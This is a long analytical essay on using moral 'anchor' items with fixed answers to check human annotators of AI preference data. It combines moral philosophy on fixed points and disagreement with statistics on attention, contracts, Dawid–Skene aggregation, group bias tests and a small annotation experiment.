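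Gert's comparison of consequences also explains why no added sentence would turn the comedian's joke into an anchor item. Annotators could agree on every morally relevant fact about the joke and still disagree about whether to allow jokes of that kind, because they rank the harms differently. Gert gives the example of speed limits. A lower limit deprives millions of people of a small freedom, driving at between 100 and 130 kilometres an hour, and will probably save some people from death or injury. Impartial people who know all this can still disagree about whether to lower the limit.

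### From acts to responses

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau invite anyone who would rather not use the word "wrong" to restate the fixed points in terms of what is morally better or worse. Like preference data, the restated claims would be comparisons, but they would compare acts rather than texts. It is better to leave the apprentice alone than to lock him up, but it does not follow that a text with the right view of the matter is a better text.

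Suppose the responses had been these:

- "Yes, it is wrong, and somebody should lock you up and see how you like it."
- "I wouldn't call it wrong, but he is terrified. Let him out now, apologise, and don't do it again."

The first reply has the correct verdict but is otherwise vindictive, while the second has the wrong verdict but gives excellent advice. A careful annotator who agrees that tormenting people is wrong could still choose either. An anchor item therefore needs responses that differ only in their verdict and what follows from it, or an instruction to prioritize the verdict. The original pair comes close to meeting the first condition, because the advice in each response follows from its verdict.

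Labeling responses to requests for help requires the further moral claim that it is wrong to help someone torment another person for fun. Suppose the user asks for three new ways to frighten the apprentice, and one response refuses while the other lists them. A claim about tormenting people does not rank these responses, since neither torments anyone. Hardly anyone would reject the further claim, but it isn't one of the ten fixed points on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's list, and it is easier to find exceptions to it. The user might be writing a novel, for example. Dataset makers who want to use such requests would have to defend this claim separately and rule out the exceptions in the prompt.

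### What the annotator has to judge

The correct label also depends on the instruction, as it did for the item about the ex. If the guidelines ask for the more helpful response and "helpful" means doing what the user asked, an annotator who chooses the refusal out of decency has labeled the pair incorrectly.

An annotator who marks the list of ways to frighten the apprentice as more helpful than the refusal is only reporting, accurately, that the list does more of what the user asked. This answers the objection that no employer can oblige an annotator to reward cruelty, which draws support from Gert's view that a job cannot impose duties that every informed, impartial and rational person would find morally unacceptable. A getaway driver, for instance, has no duty to help bank robbers escape. If there is a wrong in the annotator's case, it is more likely to lie in what the developer does with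 the report, such as training a model to produce more such lists. An annotator who foresees this has a good reason to object to the instruction or stop work, but no reason to think that the refusal did more of what the user asked.

Under some instructions, a label cannot be wrong on moral grounds. If annotators only have to say which response they prefer, someone who likes Response 2 and chooses it has labelled the item correctly, however unpleasant his taste. Checking his label against a fixed answer would mean judging his preference, when the developer only asked him to report it. Users of an old dataset therefore need to find the original guidelines before checking it against anchor items. Without the guidelines, they can say that a label endorses cruelty but not that it is an error.

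### Which of the ten fixed points can support an item

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau chose their examples to show what a moral system must contain, and some of them help little in choosing between two responses. The table sorts the examples by whether they could settle that choice when annotators have to give a moral verdict.

| Fixed point, in brief | Can it settle the choice? | What the writer of the item has to consider |
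|---|---|---|
| Killing a person for recreation is wrong | Yes | Annotators may take the prompt for fiction |
| Humiliating others simply for pleasure is wrong | Yes | The prompt has to exclude teasing that the victim enjoys or agreed to |
| Torturing people because they inconvenienced you is wrong | Yes | The act should be so plainly torture that nobody has to classify it |
| Imposing severe burdens on people because of their looks is wrong | Yes | Looks must be irrelevant, as when a landlord evicts a tenant over a birthmark, and not when a director casts a film |
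| Killing many innocent people for a mild desire is wrong | Yes | It is hard to write a prompt that a real user might send |
| Breaking a promise merely for convenience is wrong when someone relies on it | Usually | The inconvenience has to be slight and the other person's reliance serious |
| Thanking a self-sacrificing benefactor is admirable | Only if the user asks whether thanks would be admirable | An admirable act may be optional, so the claim does not answer "Do I have to thank her?" |
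| There is some moral reason to help when helping is very easy | Only if the user asks whether there is any reason to help | Other reasons may be stronger, so the claim does not answer "Must I help?" |
| One should act justly if it costs nothing, other things being equal | Not alone | The item needs another agreed claim about what justice requires in the case |
| Other people's interests sometimes matter more than our own | No | The claim is compatible with either verdict in any particular case |

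Suppose a user asks whether to give up his Saturday to help his brother move house. One response recommends that he help, and the other recommends that he rest. Both are consistent with the last claim, that other people's interests *sometimes* matter more, because this may or may not be one of those times. The claim contradicts only a response that denies it outright, such as one that tells the user that nobody else's interests ever outweigh his. A dataset's makers could ask annotators about that general doctrine, but the question would look nothing like the ordinary items around it.

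Words such as "some", "sometimes" and "other things being equal" make a moral claim easier to accept but harder to use for choosing between responses. The five claims that can be used this way with little help all describe someone who does serious harm for a bad or trivial reason. None of the listed claims about gratitude, aid or fairness is as easy to use, although each may be just as true.

### How an error theorist would label the item

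An error theorist who takes the apprentice item literally thinks Response 1's claim that the user is doing something wrong is false. He thinks the "No" that begins Response 2 is true, but that response goes on to claim that amusement is reason enough to carry on, which sounds very much like saying the user is morally permitted to do so. McPherson points out that error theory may undercut claims of permissibility as well as claims of wrongness. If it does, both responses contain a moral error, and the error theorist can't choose between them on the basis of truth.

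In practice he would choose Response 1. He might do so because he expects other careful annotators to choose it, or because he understands the instruction as a request to apply moral standards, whether or not they correspond to anything real. In the same way, someone who thinks astrology is nonsense can still correctly say that a person born on 1 August is a Leo.

Evers and Streumer's conditional claims are enough for the second approach. If it is true that tormenting people for fun is wrong if anything is, an annotator who calls it harmless has misapplied morality, just as someone who answers "Virgo" has misapplied astrology. His label is incorrect under the instruction even if nothing is really wrong. This part of the practice therefore depends only on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's claim that a moral system for beings like us has to include the fixed points, not on their further claim that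 the fixed points are true.

Correctness of this kind would not satisfy most developers. They want a model to avoid cruelty because cruelty is bad, and a developer who thought morality had no more basis than astrology would have little reason to train a model on either. But even a developer who needs the moral claim to be true can have good reason to accept it without taking it to be a conceptual truth. Philosophers have offered several such reasons that do not depend on any theory of concepts.

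### An annotator who disagrees

The differences between these reasons matter most when somebody rejects the fixed answer. An annotator might choose Response 2 for the apprentice item and, when the project's manager asks why, say that older workers did the same to him when he was an apprentice and that it made him tougher. The manager can throw out his labels, question him further, or rewrite the item.

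Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's theory gives the manager limited help. According to the theory, a person who denies a fixed point has a conceptual deficiency. This annotator does not deny that it is wrong to torment people when it does nothing but amuse the tormentor. He thinks that in this case it also does some good, so he disputes the third premise of the argument.

#### Certainty

The philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands. He was more certain that he had hands than that the premises of any sceptical argument were true. Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, applies the same reasoning to ethics. He starts with Zeno's argument that nothing moves, because anything that moved would have to complete an infinite number of tasks. Most people cannot find the flaw in this argument, but they are right to reject it, because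 the claim that cars move is far more credible than the claim that all of Zeno's premises are true. Sampson thinks the claim that it is pro tanto wrong to burn someone alive for light to read by is likewise far more credible than the abstract premises behind error theory. Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, defends a similar view, that some moral propositions have better support than the combined premises of the sceptical arguments against them.

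Sampson compares how much confidence the claims deserve, not how much people have in them. He also denies that this comparison puts any claim beyond challenge.

McPherson doubts that Moore's strategy works as well in ethics. He proposes that Moore's claim that he has hands has several strengths besides our confidence in it. Hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts the external world, and giving up belief in it would overturn nearly everything else we believe and discredit science and our everyday ways of finding things out. We are also confident that torturing children for fun is wrong, and few people disagree. But some people without philosophical training are attracted to error theory, and giving up morality would leave physics and most of our factual beliefs intact.

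Moral beliefs are also unusually easy to explain in ways unrelated to their truth. McPherson mentions research in which disgust influenced people's moral judgements, the temptation to adjust one's values to one's interests, and pressure from powerful people who benefit when others hold certain views. He compares the moral argument to pointing at a table with detachable legs to refute mereological nihilism, the theory that only things without parts exist and that what we call a table is many such things arranged in a certain way. He finds the table argument unsatisfactory and thinks moral beliefs are even easier to explain away than the belief in tables. Sampson replies that evidence of error in our reasoning counts even more heavily against the arguments for error theory, including those that try to explain moral beliefs away.

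Much of this dispute does not affect a choice between two responses. McPherson says he is sometimes tempted to think he is certain only that torturing children for fun is wrong *rather than okay*, or that it is wrong if anything is. Certainty about these claims would not be enough to refute error theory, but the first claim is all an annotator needs to choose between "that is wrong" and "that is fine".

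A manager who relies on this ground can overrule the annotator, a former apprentice, without refuting his argument. The annotator's label is defensible only if terror of this kind toughens people, the toughening is worth the terror, and the user can take credit for a benefit he did not intend. It is much more credible that the user is acting wrongly than that all three are true. This justifies correcting that one label but not excluding the annotator, because the manager has made no such comparison for his other judgements. McPherson also warns that it is conceited to assume without special reason that other people's judgement is much worse than one's own.

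#### Considered judgement

In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person starts with considered judgements, looks for principles that would explain them, and adjusts both until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that considered judgements come from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the result. Rawls also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly. Some convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance and racial discrimination, are "provisional fixed points", but a good enough argument could lead someone to give them up.

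On this approach, the manager should first ask whether the annotator's choice was a considered judgement. The annotator may have been tired or in a hurry, or thinking of his own youth rather than the boy in the prompt. If he loses pay for an unexpected answer to a gold item, he has a reason to give the expected one, so his agreement may not be a considered judgement either. Managers who want considered judgements would have to ask for them without attaching a bonus or penalty to the answer.

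The method offers less guidance if the annotator reflects calmly and does not change his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can satisfy all of Rawls's conditions and still be confident in a gross mistake. Similarly, McPherson notes that some people might still endorse the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, after hearing every argument against it. Each person also adjusts only his own beliefs, so the manager and the annotator may each reach a stable position without agreeing. The manager then has reason to reopen the item and look for an argument he has missed. If he finds none, he can keep the fixed answer, but he cannot claim that the method has shown the annotator to be wrong.

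#### Common morality

Gert thinks that nearly everyone already uses the same moral system, usually without noticing. Its rules forbid causing death, pain, disability, loss of freedom or loss of pleasure, as well as acts such as deceiving and cheating. The system also includes ideals that encourage people to prevent harm and a procedure for justifying exceptions to the rules. Under this system, most moral questions have a single right answer, but some do not. *Common Morality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Gert's book of the same name, notes that on his view people can disagree about difficult cases without having any intellectual or moral defect.

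Informed, impartial and rational people can disagree, according to Gert, for four reasons:

- They differ about whom morality protects, as with animals and foetuses.
- They rank harms and benefits differently.
- They hold different beliefs about human nature and society that nobody can verify.
- They interpret a moral rule differently.

The former apprentice's belief that terror toughens people is arguably of the third kind. If so, the manager should rewrite the item rather than punish the annotator, and the added sentence about the apprentice's bad sleep would answer the objection. If the annotator still chose Response 2, the manager would have to check the other three reasons. Morality protects the apprentice in the prompt on anyone's view, the prompt leaves little doubt that he is suffering, and it is hard to see how an impartial person could rank a laugh above his suffering. With those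 reasons ruled out, Gert's account implies that the label is wrong. Repeated choices of this kind would justify not relying on the annotator's moral judgements.

This is the most useful of the four grounds for people who write anchor items, because they can check a draft against the list before any annotator sees it. But it depends heavily on Gert's confidence about what "everyone agrees" on, and he cites no surveys to support it. A manager might also call any stubborn annotator partial or irrational, which would protect the item from criticism much as an accusation of conceptual deficiency would.

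#### Consensus

A manager might avoid the philosophical questions by defining the correct answer as the one that nearly all careful annotators choose. Under this definition, the former apprentice is unusual, and his explanation does not matter. One unusual choice is no reason to remove him, though a long series of them might show that he is careless or reads the instructions differently. If many careful annotators chose as he did, the item would no longer have a fixed answer, and the manager would have to drop or revise it. This definition makes it easier than any other to see when an item has failed.

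Consensus cannot show that the majority is wrong. Gert points out that a majority vote to take away a minority's freedom without justification would not make doing so morally acceptable. If a dataset's annotators had all come from slave-owning families in 1850, they might have agreed almost perfectly that a runaway slave should be returned to his owner. By the consensus standard, that label would have been correct and the one annotator who disagreed would have been an outlier.

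## What passing or failing an anchor item shows statistically

Dataset makers learn little from one correct answer to an anchor item, even when they are quite sure what the correct answer is, because an annotator who guesses between two responses is right half the time. Ten or a hundred correct answers are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on what else could have produced them.

### Attending or guessing

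Liu and colleagues use a latent-factor model, in which something unobserved, here the annotator's attention, helps to determine each label. With probability θ the annotator attends to an item and chooses as a randomly picked careful person would. Otherwise he guesses, and each response has a 50% chance. If p* is the probability that a careful person chooses the expected response, the annotator's chance of passing is

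P(pass) = θp* + 0.5(1 − θ)

If an attentive annotator passes an anchor item with probability p* = 0.99, an annotator who attends to a fraction θ of items and guesses on the rest passes it with probability 0.99θ + 0.5(1 − θ). This probability is 0.99 for a fully attentive annotator, 0.5 for a pure guesser, and 0.794 for one who attends to six items in ten (θ = 0.6).

A manager who sees only the pass rate can estimate θ by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.49. The division roughly doubles any sampling error. If the annotator with θ = 0.6 answers 20 anchor items, the 95% interval on θ is about ±0.36, so he might be attending to a quarter of the items or to nearly all of them. With 100 anchor items the interval is about ±0.16, and an interval of ±0.05 would require more than 1,000 items.

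Screening out guessers takes far fewer items than measuring attention. A pure guesser gets at least nine out of ten right about 1% of the time, and a fully attentive annotator does so 99.6% of the time. If one annotator in ten guessed on everything, keeping only those with nine or more right would leave roughly one guesser among every 800 people. But 36% of annotators with θ = 0.6 and 70% of those with θ = 0.8 would also pass, so ten items are enough to screen out people who do not read at all, but not many of those who skim.

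All of this requires the manager to know p*. In an example from Cai and Li, someone who chooses the expected response 60% of the time may be fully attentive to questions on which careful people split 60 to 40, or he may be answering questions on which careful people all agree but attending to only a fifth of them. The labels look the same in both cases. Anchor items remove the ambiguity because their p* is close to 1.

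When opinion is nearly even, knowing p* does not help much. With p* = 0.6, the 95% interval on θ after 100 items is about ±0.97, though θ only ranges from 0 to 1. In a companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels a company would have to inspect to tell committed annotators from careless ones. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, reducing errors to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 labels per annotator, even if the inspector knew p* for every item. The fourth dataset, in which most preferences were clear, needed far fewer.

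An expert's own opinions can make a gold item misleading. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that an annotator agrees with an expert with probability (1 + cθ)/2, where θ is the annotator's attentiveness, from 0 for a guesser to 1 for someone fully attentive, and c measures how far careful annotators and the expert lean the same way. On a single item, c is 4(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert choose Response 1. Suppose 80% of careful annotators would let the comedian keep his joke, but the expert would tell him to drop it 90% of the time. Then c is −0.48, and a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 26% of the time, while a guesser agrees 50% of the time. Using the comedian item as a gold item would therefore penalise annotators for reading it carefully.

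A manager should not treat a very low score on anchor items as a sign of inattention, because a guesser is as unlikely to get none out of ten right as all ten (about one chance in 1,000 each). Someone who scores zero has almost certainly been reading the items. He may have misunderstood the instruction, the software may have swapped his answers, or he may reject the fixed answers. The formula would give him a θ of about −1, which is outside the model's allowed range.

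A manager can also check attention by giving annotators some items twice, which requires no agreed answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that an annotator who guesses matches his earlier label half the time, and that one who pays attention matches it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest wavering. If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive annotator agrees with himself 95% of the time. A repeated comedian item would then separate attention from guessing almost as well as an anchor item does, without anyone having to decide whether the joke is wrong. Someone who always clicks the left response would pass this check unless the responses swapped sides, but he would fail about half of the anchor items.

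### Annotators who adjust their effort

So far θ has been a fixed trait of the annotator, but attention takes effort, and annotators can decide how much effort the pay is worth. Liu and colleagues therefore treat annotation as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it cannot fully observe. The company first offers a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator's θ, estimated from n gold items, is above a pass mark. The annotator, who dislikes risk and finds each extra bit of effort harder than the last, then chooses the θ that suits him best.

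If an annotator's effort were fixed and clearly above the pass mark, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with the number of gold items. If 100 items left a 1% chance of error, 400 would leave a chance of about one in 100 million.

An annotator who chooses his effort will relax once the test is accurate enough that he can work a little less and still be nearly certain to pass. In the simplest case that Liu and colleagues work through, his score varies around his true effort with a standard error of 1/√n, where n is the number of items. He stops relaxing when the effort saved is no longer worth the lost chance of a bonus, which leaves him above the pass mark by a margin roughly proportional to √(log n / n). Adding items therefore makes the test more precise, but it also brings annotators' true effort closer to the pass mark.

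The company's shortfall, compared with an ideal arrangement in which it could observe and dictate effort, shrinks only at the rate 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 gold items to 400 cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3. The annotator's effort approaches the ideal level more slowly, because the bound that Liu and colleagues prove is on the square of the gap. Quadrupling the items therefore reduces the bound on the gap itself by only about a third. They also show that no pass-or-fail bonus that keeps the annotator at the ideal effort can improve on the 1/√(n log n) rate in the worst case.

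Paying a small amount for each correct gold item works better in theory. The shortfall then shrinks at the rate 1/n, so using four times as many items cuts it to a quarter. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract has a faster rate when annotators can choose any level of effort. But paying per item gives the company less control over which level they choose.

These rates depend on two assumptions that gold items can easily violate. The first is that a single p* describes every attentive annotator, which is roughly true if nearly everyone agrees and false if people differ for reasons of their own. The second is that annotators have the same θ on gold items as on all other items. These assumptions are the basis for Liu and colleagues' advice to use gold items whose answers are certain and whose format is ordinary.

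Moral anchor items are hard to pass off as ordinary ones, because annotators can recognise them by their subject even when the layout matches. Suppose an annotator attends to 40% of ordinary items, but recognises half of the anchor items as tests and reads those with full attention. His θ on anchor items is then 0.7, and he passes 84% of them instead of 70%. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold items, up to about a hundred, partly because annotators can exploit a small set. But the fixed points that can settle a choice between two responses nearly all concern someone who does serious harm for a trivial reason, and a hundred such stories would stand out in a dataset of mostly recipes and cover letters.

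### Opposed views, equal scores

Suppose two careful annotators disagree about whether the comedian should drop his joke but agree that locking up the apprentice is wrong. If each passes anchor items with probability 0.99, they are equally likely to pass 20 out of 20, so that score from an unknown annotator gives no evidence about which of the two he resembles.

The standard way to answer this is to compute the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Each of the two annotators has an 82% chance of passing all 20 items, so the ratio is 1. Someone who began with even odds about the unknown annotator's view of the joke should still have even odds. A thousand more anchor items wouldn't change the odds, because each one multiplies them by 1.

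The ratio would change if people's views on contested questions were correlated with their performance on anchor items, though small differences change it slowly. Suppose people who side with the comedian pass 98% of anchor items and his critics pass 99%. After an annotator passes 20 in a row, the odds that the annotator is a critic rise from even to about 55 to 45. The manager would learn which side the annotator is probably on, but not which side is right.

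Anchor items are also a poor measure of finer differences in moral judgement, even where a right answer exists. Item response theory, a branch of test theory, models each answer as the joint result of a person's trait and the properties of the question. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, set out the common two-parameter version. If t is the person's level of the trait, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination (how steeply the chance of passing rises with the trait), then

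P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(t − b))

P rises with t at the rate aP(1 − P), and a pass-or-fail answer has variance P(1 − P). The item's information about t is the square of that rate divided by the variance, which is a²P(1 − P). More information narrows the interval around the estimate of t.

An item that a person passes half the time provides 0.25a² of information about their moral judgement, where a is the item's discrimination. If they pass it 99% of the time, it provides 0.0099a², about 25 times less. A hundred items that a person passes 99% of the time therefore measure their moral judgement about as precisely as four items of equal discrimination that they pass half the time.

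This is consistent with the advice to choose items with certain answers, because one calculation measures how informative an item is about attention and the other how informative it is about moral judgement. Paying attention raises the chance of passing the apprentice item from 50% to 99%, so the item is informative about attention. Somewhat better or worse moral judgement barely changes that chance, since almost anyone who reads the item sees the answer. The item would be informative about the judgement of someone who really wavered over it, but very few people do.

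If the makers remedied this by writing harder moral items, which careful annotators pass only half the time, consensus could no longer justify the fixed answers. They would need one of the other grounds, for claims far less certain than the wrongness of tormenting an apprentice. The comedian item splits people in the right proportions, but it has no agreed answer that people with better judgement would be more likely to give. A score on items like that would place annotators along a range of opinion about mockery and offence.

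### Estimating error without gold items

Managers who have several labels for each item can estimate how often each annotator is wrong without knowing any of the answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from the answers on record, and the method has been a workhorse of crowdsourcing ever since. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project on recognising emotions in video, describes the procedure as a loop:

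1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from the labels people gave.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until little changes or a set number of rounds is up.

The third step can overturn a majority. Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ann chooses Response 1 and the other two choose Response 2. If both responses were equally likely to be correct beforehand, Ann's label makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of Response 1. Ben's and Carl's labels each multiply those odds by 2/3, which leaves them at 4 to 1.

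The full method gives each annotator a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, instead of a single figure. For each label that might be correct, the table contains the probability that the annotator gives each possible label. It would show, for example, if an annotator almost always recognised wrong conduct but also condemned much that is harmless. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists the assumptions behind the method: each annotator behaves the same way throughout, and different annotators' errors are independent of each other given the correct label.

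Anchor items can help with one weakness of the method. The recorded labels fit equally well if we reverse every estimated answer and assume that the annotators who seemed reliable are consistently wrong. Managers normally rule this out by assuming that most people are right more often than not. A few items with fixed answers would also rule it out, and they are a better basis for doing so because they don't require trusting the majority.

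The assumption of constant behaviour is the more serious problem. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) points out that in the Dawid–Skene model, an annotator's response depends on an item only through its correct label, so the model treats an obvious case and a subtle one with the same answer alike. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) mentions dentists who often disagreed when they examined X-rays for decay, some being consistently more inclined than others to see it. A dentist who never misses a large cavity may be no better than his colleagues at judging a faint shadow.

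Suppose an annotator is right on 99% of anchor items but only 70% of harder items that also have a correct answer, such as whether a landlord's misleading reply to a tenant counts as deception. A manager who assumed 99% accuracy on 800 of the harder items would expect 8 mistakes, but there would be about 240. The estimated labels would also be less accurate, because this annotator, credited with 99% accuracy, would outvote five colleagues correctly credited with 70%, although he is no better than any of them on these items.

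A labeler's attention may be the same on anchor items and harder items even if their accuracy is not. If attention, θ, is the same on both, a manager can estimate the labeler's accuracy on the harder items by multiplying θ by p*, the accuracy a careful person would achieve on them. But the manager cannot estimate that p* from anchor items. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* extends the older models by giving each item its own difficulty, discrimination and chance of a lucky guess. Estimating these for difficult items requires labels on those items.

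On contested items, the method is likely to penalize annotators for holding a minority view, which is worse than misjudging an error rate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, explains that Dawid–Skene and its successors assume each item has one hidden correct label and treat disagreement as noise. If most annotators would let the comedian keep his joke, the method will probably settle on that answer, count the dissenters' labels as errors, and then give those annotators less weight on other items. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) similarly warns that its ability estimates could be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views.

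Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, labeling 500 items. Each item had two possible labels and received five annotations. The groups held opposite views on "divisive" items. As the share of these items rose, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene method and three related models still recovered the majority's labels but recovered fewer of the minority's. The paper's own model, also called NUTMEG, estimates a separate correct label for each group, and it recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of how reliably each annotator avoided careless labels had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, one of the older models. Ivey and colleagues observe that a manager who relied on a model like MACE could mistake good annotators who disagree for bad ones.

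The simulation favours NUTMEG somewhat, because the simulated annotators matched the model's assumptions, with every careful member of a group giving the same answer. Representing small groups takes more annotations per item. With 30% of annotators in the minority, five per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views, but with 10% in the minority, more than 15 were needed. The manager also has to know or infer who belongs to which group.

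Because NUTMEG gives each group its own correct label, even on an anchor item, it would record Response 2 as the right answer for any group whose members consistently chose it for the apprentice. Makers who believe that tormenting people for fun is wrong, whoever is judging, would have to fix the label for all groups on anchor items and let it vary only on contested ones. They would then have to consider whether the group was reading the item differently.

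### When an anchor item screens out a group

Suppose a project translates its anchor items, and "terrified of the dark" becomes something closer to "not fond of the dark". Careful readers of the translation will be less inclined to condemn the user. If all ten anchor items have faults of this kind, so that attentive readers pass each with probability 0.85, only 54% of those readers will get nine or more right, compared with 99.6% of attentive people who read the original. Under the latent-factor model, these readers would appear to attend to 71% of items, although they read every word. If they made up 20% of the annotators before the screening, they would make up 12% afterwards, and the dataset would also lose the excluded readers' labels on every other subject.

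Test theorists call this differential item functioning. An item has it if people who are equal in the trait it should measure have different chances of passing depending on their group. Wallin and Huang contrast it with "impact", a real difference between the groups in the trait itself. If one group contained more careless people, its pass rate would be lower even on a fair item.

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compared different groups' labels of the same online comments and found that younger people and non-native speakers were less likely to call a comment aggressive or toxic. They might have read the comments less carefully, understood the words differently or set a higher bar for toxicity, and raw comparisons cannot separate these explanations.

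A proper test matches people on carefulness before comparing the groups. The matching variable can be a person's total score on the gold items or the rest score, which leaves out the item being tested. In this invented example, which uses the rest score, 300 readers of the original and 300 readers of the translation have answered the apprentice item and nine others.

| Other gold items correct | Original: pass / fail | Translation: pass / fail | Odds ratio |
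|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | 190 / 10 | 160 / 40 | 4.75 |
| 7 or fewer | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 2.33 |

*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which combines the rows into one odds ratio. For each row, one multiplies the original readers' passes by the translation readers' failures and divides by the number of people in the row, which gives 19 and 17.5. The same calculation with the original readers' failures and the translation readers' passes gives 4 and 7.5. The combined ratio is the first sum, 36.5, divided by the second, 11.5, or about 3.2. A fair item would have a ratio near 1. Here, among people who did about equally well on the other items, those who read the original have roughly three times the odds of passing.

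Two other tests can find patterns that a single ratio hides. Logistic regression uses a person's rest score, group and the interaction between them to predict whether that person passes the item. A group effect means that the item is harder for one group at every level of care, and an interaction means that the gap changes with care. A likelihood-ratio test fits the two-parameter model twice, once with the same a and b for both groups and once with separate values, and checks whether the separate values improve the fit by more than chance would explain.

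All of these tests need people who fail, and few people fail a good anchor item. If 99% of careful people in one group pass and 97% in the other, samples of 100 from each group will have about one failure and three failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 from each group, the difference between 10 failures and 30 would be clear evidence. A small project therefore has little chance of detecting the problem, even when it triples one group's failure rate.

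The tests can also flag the wrong items, because the matching score consists of items that may themselves be unfair. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, three of them fair. The fourth and fifth favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If an analyst wrongly uses the fifth item as the fair standard, it appears fair, the three fair items appear biased by 0.8 in the opposite direction, and the favoured group appears to have 0.8 more of the trait. This mistaken description fits the answers exactly as well as the true one, so no amount of data from these five items can show which is correct.

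One solution is to assume that most items are fair and choose the description of the data with the least total bias, which in this example recovers the truth. But if one culture's assumptions have shaped most of a project's anchor items, this method will flag the few neutral ones as biased. It would be safer to match annotators on checks with no moral content, such as instructed checks, repeated items, or pairs in which one response belongs to a different prompt. If annotators who do equally well on these checks still differ on the anchor items, the difference is probably not due to carelessness.

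A difference between groups in how often they fail an item may still be due to wording or to values, and the statistics do not separate the two. Wallin and Huang stress that a flagged item is not necessarily unfair, and that someone has to examine its content and purpose. For an attention check, the cause hardly matters, because an item that careful members of one group often fail is a bad test of attention for them. The cause matters a great deal if the makers want to check the stored labels, because they should repair a badly translated item but re-examine the case for the fixed answer if the groups' values really differ. They may still conclude that the answer was right and the group is wrong.

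The relevant group may also be one that nobody thought to record. Few projects would ask annotators whether they had ever been apprentices, yet former apprentices might well read the storeroom item differently from everyone else. Mixture models can infer hidden groups from patterns in the answers, but they have to estimate both group membership and item fairness from the same data. It would be quicker to ask some of the people who chose Response 2 to explain why.

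## Experiments with known-answer questions

The formulas for gold items assume that annotators who pass these items also label ordinary items more accurately. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 90 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Those who passed were more accurate, but the experiment was small and nearly all the questions were easy.

### Real gold items against instructed checks

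Each annotator compared nine pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset about safety, and chose the safer response. Seven pairs were ordinary items and two were gold items, one about harvesting an endangered species and the other about making an ex feel bad. Half the annotators saw the gold items unaltered. The other half saw them with an added line naming the response to choose, which turned them into instructed checks. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold items right.

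The wording was otherwise the same, so the main difference was that annotators had to read and compare the responses to pass an unaltered pair, but only had to notice one line to pass an instructed check. The table gives their accuracy on the seven ordinary items.

| Gold items | Annotators who passed both | Annotators who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
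| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Even the larger gap amounts to less than one extra mistake per person over seven items. Liu and colleagues conclude that real gold items are better than instructed checks at identifying good annotators. That is plausible, but 90 people are too few to establish it. If every answer is treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is roughly 5 percentage points at least, which is larger than the 4.1-point difference. The 11-point gap is better supported, unless only a handful of annotators failed.

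They also suggest that the real gold items influenced annotators more. The gap can't show this, because careful people would do better on both kinds of item even if the gold items influenced nobody. Testing it would require comparing the average accuracy of everyone in each half, or adding a group with no gold items.

The instructed checks may also have been at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues picked the named response at random, so an annotator who overlooked the added line could still pass if that response happened to be the safer one. An attentive annotator might have been unwilling to choose a plainly unsafe response when the standing instruction was to choose the safer one. Both errors would make the annotators who passed look more like those who failed.

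Accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's existing labels. The experimenters used only ordinary pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. This made the labels more dependable, but it also removed most of the pairs that careful people might dispute. Some of the remaining pairs are still awkward. In one, a traveller asks about smuggling weapons. One response suggests hiding them in a car exhaust, and the other advises against smuggling but then recommends packing any weapons in carry-on bags.

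Annotators who failed an unaltered gold item were still right about four times in five, so discarding all their labels would remove about four correct labels for every wrong one.

### Choosing gold items by a reward model's certainty

To find the pairs about which their reward model was most certain, Liu and colleagues gave each pair a certainty score. If the model gives Response 1 a probability p of being preferred, the score is

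c = 2 × |p − 1/2|

The value of c is 0 when the model predicts an even split and close to 1 when it gives one option almost all the probability. A lead of 4 points in the reward score gives c = 0.96, and the two gold items in the experiment had leads of more than 9 points.

One check of the method compared a reward model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six datasets. On most datasets, the model matched over 90% of the labels in the most certain tenth of pairs, and agreement was lower when less certain pairs were included. Two smaller reward models showed the same pattern.

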